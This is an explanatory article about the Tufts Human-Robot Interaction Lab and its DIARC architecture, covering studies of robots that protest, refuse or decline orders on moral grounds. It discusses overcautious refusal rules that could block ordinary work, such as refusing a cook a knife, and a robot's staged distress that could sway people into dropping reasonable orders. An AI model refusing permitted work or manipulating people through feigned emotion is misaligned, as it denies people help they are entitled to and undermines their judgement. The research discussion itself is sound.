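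Tufts started a doctoral programme in human-robot interaction in autumn 2017 and a master's programme in September 2018. Tufts Now called it the first graduate degree programme of its kind in the United States. Students must take ethics alongside robot design, control and programming. Scheutz directs both programmes. He later became the first Karol Family Applied Technology Professor, a post that Steven Karol and his wife Michelle endowed.

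The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for much of the work on DIARC. Scheutz's Robotics Summit biography lists more than $30 million in government and industry grants over fifteen years. That figure includes projects on which he was only a co-investigator, so the laboratory probably received less. According to the World Science Festival, he has been a programme manager of the Center for Applied Brain and Cognitive Sciences, which Tufts runs jointly with a US Army research centre at Natick.

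The laboratory joined the Partnership on AI, through which companies, universities and others exchange ideas on topics including safety and privacy. The Partnership's entry for the laboratory, *Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University (HRI Lab)*, is on its old website, so the membership may have lapsed. Scheutz is also president and chief executive of the company Thinking Robots. The laboratory has a web page for a DIARC code repository, introduced with the abstract of *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Affect and Reflection Cognitive DIARC Architecture* (2019).

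### Language models inside DIARC

In November 2026, the Tufts HRI Lab's *Our Team* page listed Scheutz, six doctoral students, and Krause as laboratory manager. Among the students, Helen Lu is building generative AI into symbolic architectures so that robots can work with people on creative tasks. Amitis Hamidi combines symbolic reasoning with large language models to help robots solve problems and recover from failures. Kaveh Eskandari studies how language models reason and argue. Emily Ertle works partly with a biology laboratory on how groups of cells make decisions.

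The group still works on instruction, but now combines it with other ways of learning. A 2024 paper covers robots that respond to corrected instructions, and a 2025 paper covers learning long tasks from a few demonstrations. Other papers from those years combine symbolic planning with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, so that a robot can adapt when its surroundings change. Scheutz and his students have also examined language models critically, for instance in a 2025 paper on their limited ability to track what people in a conversation believe.

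The most direct link to DIARC is a system that Lu, Scheutz and three co-workers described in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025). It uses OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. OpenVLA is built around the language model Llama 2 and outputs each robot action as seven numbers. DIARC receives a user's command and passes it to OpenVLA, which controls a simulated robot.

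While OpenVLA runs, the system also extracts the model's internal activity as 33 "hidden states", one from the input stage and one from each of the 32 layers. Each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers map these lists to symbolic statements, which DIARC adds to its beliefs. One statement might be that the gripper is holding a cup.

DIARC needs such statements because it normally checks an action's conditions before, during and after the action. When it tells a robot to pick up a cup, for example, it checks that the cup has left the table. A network that turns images directly into movements doesn't list these conditions, so reading its hidden states could let DIARC follow what is happening and stop or explain an action. OpenVLA's role in DIARC is thus much like ACT-R's in 2013, since each adds abilities that the rest of the system lacks.

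Relying on the network's internal activity for these checks is risky. If OpenVLA mistakes an empty gripper for a full one, its hidden states may well contain the same mistake, and DIARC would then wrongly record that the robot had the cup. A separate check with DIARC's vision component would be safer.

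## Why did the laboratory turn to moral competence, and what did it build?

Scheutz gave two main reasons for building robots that can reason about right and wrong. The first, which came directly out of his work on affect, is that people treat robots as social partners, so a robot can hurt them emotionally as well as physically. The second is that a robot that makes its own decisions will get into situations its designers did not foresee.

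### The affect dilemma

In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* (2012), Scheutz argued that there are moral reasons both for and against giving robots affect. In his example, a medical robot helps an elderly woman out of bed and she shows pain. The robot can do its job without reacting, but she may well conclude that it doesn't care, because people take a blank response for indifference. This is a reason to build robots that recognise affect and respond to it.

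Such a robot might only display affect or might really have it, and its dealings with people might go badly or well. Scheutz saw a possible harm in all four cases:

| | Interaction goes badly | Interaction goes well |
|---|---|---|
| The robot only displays affect | The robot's inept responses hurt people | People bond with a robot that feels nothing and could exploit them |
| The robot has affect | The mismatch can hurt both sides | The robot can suffer much as people do |

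He thought that nobody could stop the development of robots and that people would not give up their emotions, so he chose genuine affect as the lesser evil. He also favored it because models of affect help to test psychological theories and affective control can save computation. Very complex robots may also develop affective states without anyone designing them, much as a computer can become very slow when it keeps moving data in and out of memory.

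His other reasons were ethical. In an emergency, a robot has no time to work out every consequence of every action, and fixed rules fail in situations their designers did not foresee. A negative affective state might stop the robot from acting badly in such cases, though Scheutz considered affect neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions.

He also hoped that giving robots genuine affect would protect people from one-sided attachments. Human emotions evolved among creatures that could return them. A robot that moves and adapts by itself can trigger the same emotions without returning them, and Scheutz reported that this happens even with the Roomba vacuum cleaner. If robots had genuine affect, the bond could at least be mutual. He accepted that this would trade human suffering for possible robot suffering.

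This last argument is weak. A robot that can love might not love its owner, so the attachment could stay one-sided. Manufacturers could also make thousands of copies of a robot that suffers, and Scheutz does not estimate how much such suffering would be too much. Making robots seem less like companions would be a safer remedy, but he thought it would be difficult or impossible to stop people from reacting as they do.

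### Robots that object

The laboratory had already been studying disobedient robots. In team experiments published in 2009 and 2011, robots could refuse commands that did not advance the team's goal. According to Scheutz, people accepted these refusals partly because the robots gave reasons and partly because their voices expressed emotion.

Gordon Briggs, then Scheutz's student, wanted to know whether a robot's objections could also make people behave better. *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2012) reported the first results, and a longer study followed in 2014. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reviewed these experiments and several variations.

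Each participant first saw a small humanoid Nao robot finish building a red tower out of soda cans. The participant then had to tell the robot to knock down towers of different colours. It obeyed until the participant chose the red one, then protested. If the participant insisted, it kept protesting and eventually acted distressed. After three repeated requests, it knocked the tower down.

When the robot protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Those who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order to knock it down, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in. The researchers found the same effect when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot was not humanoid, and when it communicated by text.

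These results are evidence about people's reactions, not a robot's moral reasoning, because a hidden operator controlled the robot. Participants also gave up very little by sparing a tower of cans. More awkwardly, the robot's distress was an act, and Scheutz had warned that this kind of affect could be used to exploit people. The same display could presumably lead someone to drop a reasonable order.

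### What moral competence consists of

Scheutz described moral competence as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions that people tend to agree on. He gave this definition in *teaching robots right from wrong*, an article from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, one of his partners in this work. Another partner was Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) started from what makes people morally competent and asked how to give a robot the same capacities.

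They divided moral competence into four components. A case Scheutz used elsewhere helps illustrate them. A robot is caring for a patient at home when the patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot knows the medication would be harmless, but it has to consult a remote supervisor before giving any, and the connection is down.

- **Norms, with the language and concepts to discuss them.** The robot needs to represent both the rule about the supervisor and the duty to relieve pain, and to understand words such as "allowed".
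- **Moral cognition and affect.** It has to recognise that the patient's pain matters morally and that both available choices would violate something.
- **Moral decision-making and action.** It has to choose between breaking the rule and leaving the patient in pain, and then act.
- **Moral communication.** It has to explain its choice to the patient, and later to the supervisor.

The US Office of Naval Research funded a project on this subject. Tucker (2014), in the news site Defense One, put the award at $7.5 million over five years, for researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown. Naval Technology reported the same sum and universities. According to Brown University (2014), Scheutz was the principal investigator, and Malle and Rensselaer's Selmer Bringsjord were co-investigators.

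Tufts University's page on the project lists three aims: to identify what human moral competence rests on, to model it in interactions between people and robots, and to demonstrate robots that reason and act ethically. The team planned a series of reasoning systems to run within DIARC. The first and fastest would only flag situations that might raise an ethical question. The next would combine deduction with analogy, and the slower ones would use richer logics. The robot would also be able to give arguments in English for its decisions.

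One of the project's papers won an award at the 2015 HRI conference for showing that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. That complicates the plan, because a robot that copied human norms perfectly might still act in ways people think a robot should not.

### The case for explicit ethical agents

The care robot comes from Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2014), which uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has precautions built into its design, such as a robot's collision avoidance, while an explicit one can identify ethical information about a situation and reason about what to do.

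Precautions work only in the situations that designers thought of. Scheutz imagined a cat that jumps onto a stationary Roomba. The Roomba starts moving, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The Roomba can't detect the harm, so it can't learn to avoid causing it again.

Scheutz then tried to repair an ordinary robot, one that simply performs action A in situation S, by adding to its decision rule:

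1. Block any action on a list of forbidden ones. The robot may then do nothing, and sometimes doing nothing is wrong too.
2. Treat inaction as one more option and choose the best permitted one. But every option may be forbidden.
3. In that case, choose the forbidden option with the highest utility, the robot's numerical score for how good an action is. But the score may ignore how serious each wrong is.
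4. Include moral costs in the score. Ordinary costs can then still tip the balance. A robot might call for help and wait beside a badly wounded person because carrying the person to hospital would use too much energy.

Scheutz concluded that robots need explicit representations of norms, duties and values, and the ability to weigh them and justify the result. A human carer who couldn't reach the supervisor would consider how bad the pain was and whether they could defend breaking the rule afterwards.

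The list shows that simple repairs fail, but explicit reasoning might fail too. A robot that weighs a duty against a rule has to make much the same comparison as in step 4, only without numbers. Scheutz wrote that it was unclear what human moral competence consists of, but he thought roboticists had to proceed before psychologists and philosophers agreed. A simpler way to resolve the care robot's dilemma is for the people in charge of the patient's care to decide in advance what the robot should do when the connection fails.

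In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that the usual reasons for building moral machines, including the prevention of harm, are inadequate. They placed the burden of proof on those who want to build such machines and called for a halt to commercial development until that burden is met.

Scheutz's 2014 chapter partly explains the turn to moral competence by arguing that robots work in an open world, where nobody can write down every case beforehand. This is true, but it is also a problem for his own robots, since somebody has to supply their norms and the exceptions to them. His case seems strongest for robots that take spoken orders, because they have to accept or decline each order and always obeying is clearly a bad policy.

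### How a robot declines an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a mechanism for this into DIARC. They listed five conditions for accepting a directive, which is an utterance by which a person tells or asks a robot to do something:

- **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do it?
- **Capacity:** is it physically able to do it, now and normally?
- **Goal priority and timing:** can it do it right now?
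- **Social role and obligation:** does its role oblige it to do it?
- **Normative permissibility:** would doing it violate a norm?

Hardly anyone would object to a robot that refuses because it lacks the knowledge or the ability. Briggs and colleagues illustrated the other two reasons with examples of what can go wrong without them. A robot without a sense of roles might follow any stranger who asked it to. If a builder asked for one more plank, a robot without a sense of property might tear one off the neighbour's fence.

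The central rule is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what the person wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Its obligations depend on the person's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but only an administrator can oblige it to pursue certain others. The robot has permission to leave φ undone if φ could harm any agent, including the robot itself.

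In the demonstration, a Nao stands near the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot has no information about the edge yet, so it adopts the goal. Its walking program first checks the sonar, which detects nothing to stand on. The goal fails, DIARC records that there is no support ahead, and the robot gives this as its reason for refusing.

The person repeats the order. This time DIARC infers from the stored fact that walking forward is unsafe, so the robot never adopts the goal and tells the person why. The person then promises to catch the robot. The safety rule allows for exceptions, and the promise counts as one. When the person gives the order a third time, the robot walks off the edge.

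The two refusals sound alike, but in the first the robot reports a failed action, and in the second it applies a norm. The person learns what the obstacle is and can do something about it. But none of the published rules checks whether the person can catch the robot or intends to, so someone with the right role could lie to the robot and get it to walk into a destructive fall.

The definition of danger is also too broad for ordinary life, because many useful actions could harm someone. A robot that applied the rule consistently could refuse to hand a cook a knife. Briggs and Scheutz presented the work as a proof of concept. They had written the robot's explanations case by case and had not yet tested the mechanism systematically.

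### Knives, flowers and saucepans

A year later, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) proposed two ways of representing norms in DIARC in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*. One was a set of context-dependent rules with confidence intervals, like those in the 2019 overview. In their example, a person in a kitchen asks for something to cut a tomato. The robot is 0.95 confident that an object has a sharp edge and certain that it is in a kitchen, and the rule that sharp objects in kitchens are for cutting has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.76, the lower limit of the robot's confidence that the object, a knife, is for cutting. When the robot hands over the knife, it may hold the handle instead of the blade if the blade is dirty.

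The other way was analogy. Before acting, the robot compares its plan with situations stored in memory. Suppose it is about to approach the person from behind with the knife, without a word. Its memory contains three scenes:

| Stored scene | Morally acceptable? | Similarity to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone creeps up on a person and hits them with a baseball bat | No | 0.4465 |
| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | Yes | 0.4285 |
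| Someone warns others while passing behind them with a hot saucepan | Yes | 0.2910 |

The closest match is the attack with the bat, so the robot changes its plan and adds a warning. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

The example is appealing because nobody had to write a rule against approaching people silently with a knife. But the algorithm uses only the closest match, and the scene with the bat was closer than the one with the flowers by just 0.018. A slightly different description could have reversed the order, and the robot would then have walked up silently with the knife. It would be safer to treat any close match with a violent scene as a warning.

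By 2019 DIARC had a simpler check that applied to every action. Before starting an action, DIARC verifies that the action is not forbidden and would not lead to a forbidden state, according to Scheutz and colleagues. People can also teach the robot new norms by telling it.

### When a question sounds like consent

A check of this kind can come too late in a conversation. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, found such a case in DIARC. Tom Williams had by then moved from Tufts to the Colorado School of Mines. In their example, a person tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are present. DIARC resolved ambiguous phrases before it checked whether an order was permissible, so the robot would ask whether the person meant Alice or Bob. If the person then named Alice, the robot would refuse to punch her, but its question would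 already have implied that it was willing to punch somebody.

In earlier studies by Jackson and Williams, people who observed such exchanges became more convinced that the robot considered the action permissible, and they came to see the action as more permissible themselves.

To fix this, the laboratory moved the moral check earlier. DIARC now simulates each interpretation of the order in a temporary copy of its world model. If several are feasible and permissible, the robot asks only about those. If only one is, it says that it assumes the person meant that one and begins. If none is, it explains why it can't do any of them. For instance, if the robot is told to get "the vase" when one vase is too fragile to move, it fetches the plastic one and says why.

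Jackson and Williams tested this with 80 people, who each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office asks a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. The robot either asks which of two cash boxes he means or says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. The results favored the hypothesis that the refusal made people think the robot considered the theft less permissible. The data were about 12,900 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the hypothesis that the refusal made no difference. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 18.7 for people's own view of the theft, which is still strong evidence.

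The study had no group that saw the request without any reply, so it can't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. Jackson and Williams worded their conclusion to allow for both. Any clear refusal might have worked as well in this scene. Simulating each interpretation helps more in cases like the vases, where one interpretation is acceptable and another is not, but the experiment did not include such a case.

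The wording of a refusal matters too. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, 58 people watched a player ask the robot Pepper either to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in an absent player's wallet. Pepper replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or a rebuke. People found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request, and liked the robot less after it. They found the mild question not quite harsh enough for the wallet request, though the evidence for this was weaker.

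Briggs and colleagues took these results as a reason not to let neural networks write a robot's replies, and they criticised GPT-3, a language model from 2020. That warning is dated now that language models routinely refuse harmful requests and can adjust their tone to the offence. They also objected that a system trained only on examples of good behaviour may have no explicit principle to cite, and this objection still has some force. Such a system can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, whereas the robot on the table named the fact that had stopped it. Now that the laboratory is adding language models to DIARC, it could let DIARC decide whether to refuse and leave the wording to the language model.

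### How much the focus changed

The publication list on Tufts University's project page suggests a real change. From 2014 onwards it includes papers on blame, consent, learning norms from uncertain evidence and resolving conflicts between norms. The framework for moral competence changed as well. In 2014 one of its four components was "moral cognition and affect", but none of the five elements in a later version (norms, vocabulary, judgement, action and communication) has affect in its name.

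The naval grant expanded a line of work that already existed. Scheutz and Charles Crowell had presented a paper on the social and ethical implications of autonomous robots in 2007, and the first experiment with refusals appeared in 2009. The protest study and the affect dilemma both date from 2012.

The laboratory also continued to work on affect. The grant's plan included a "robust treatment of affective processes" in moral perception, action and communication, and in 2015 Jason Wilson and Scheutz published a model of how empathy shapes moral judgements. The project page also lists the affect dilemma paper and a 2011 study of robot affect. Both are older than the grant, so their inclusion shows only that the team considered affect and moral competence related.

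In the 2019 overview, Scheutz and colleagues still named affect among DIARC's distinguishing features, and the component that used affect to prioritise goals also checked for forbidden actions. But the 2015 refusal rules contain no term for affect, so mood did not influence whether the robot on the table was allowed to refuse.
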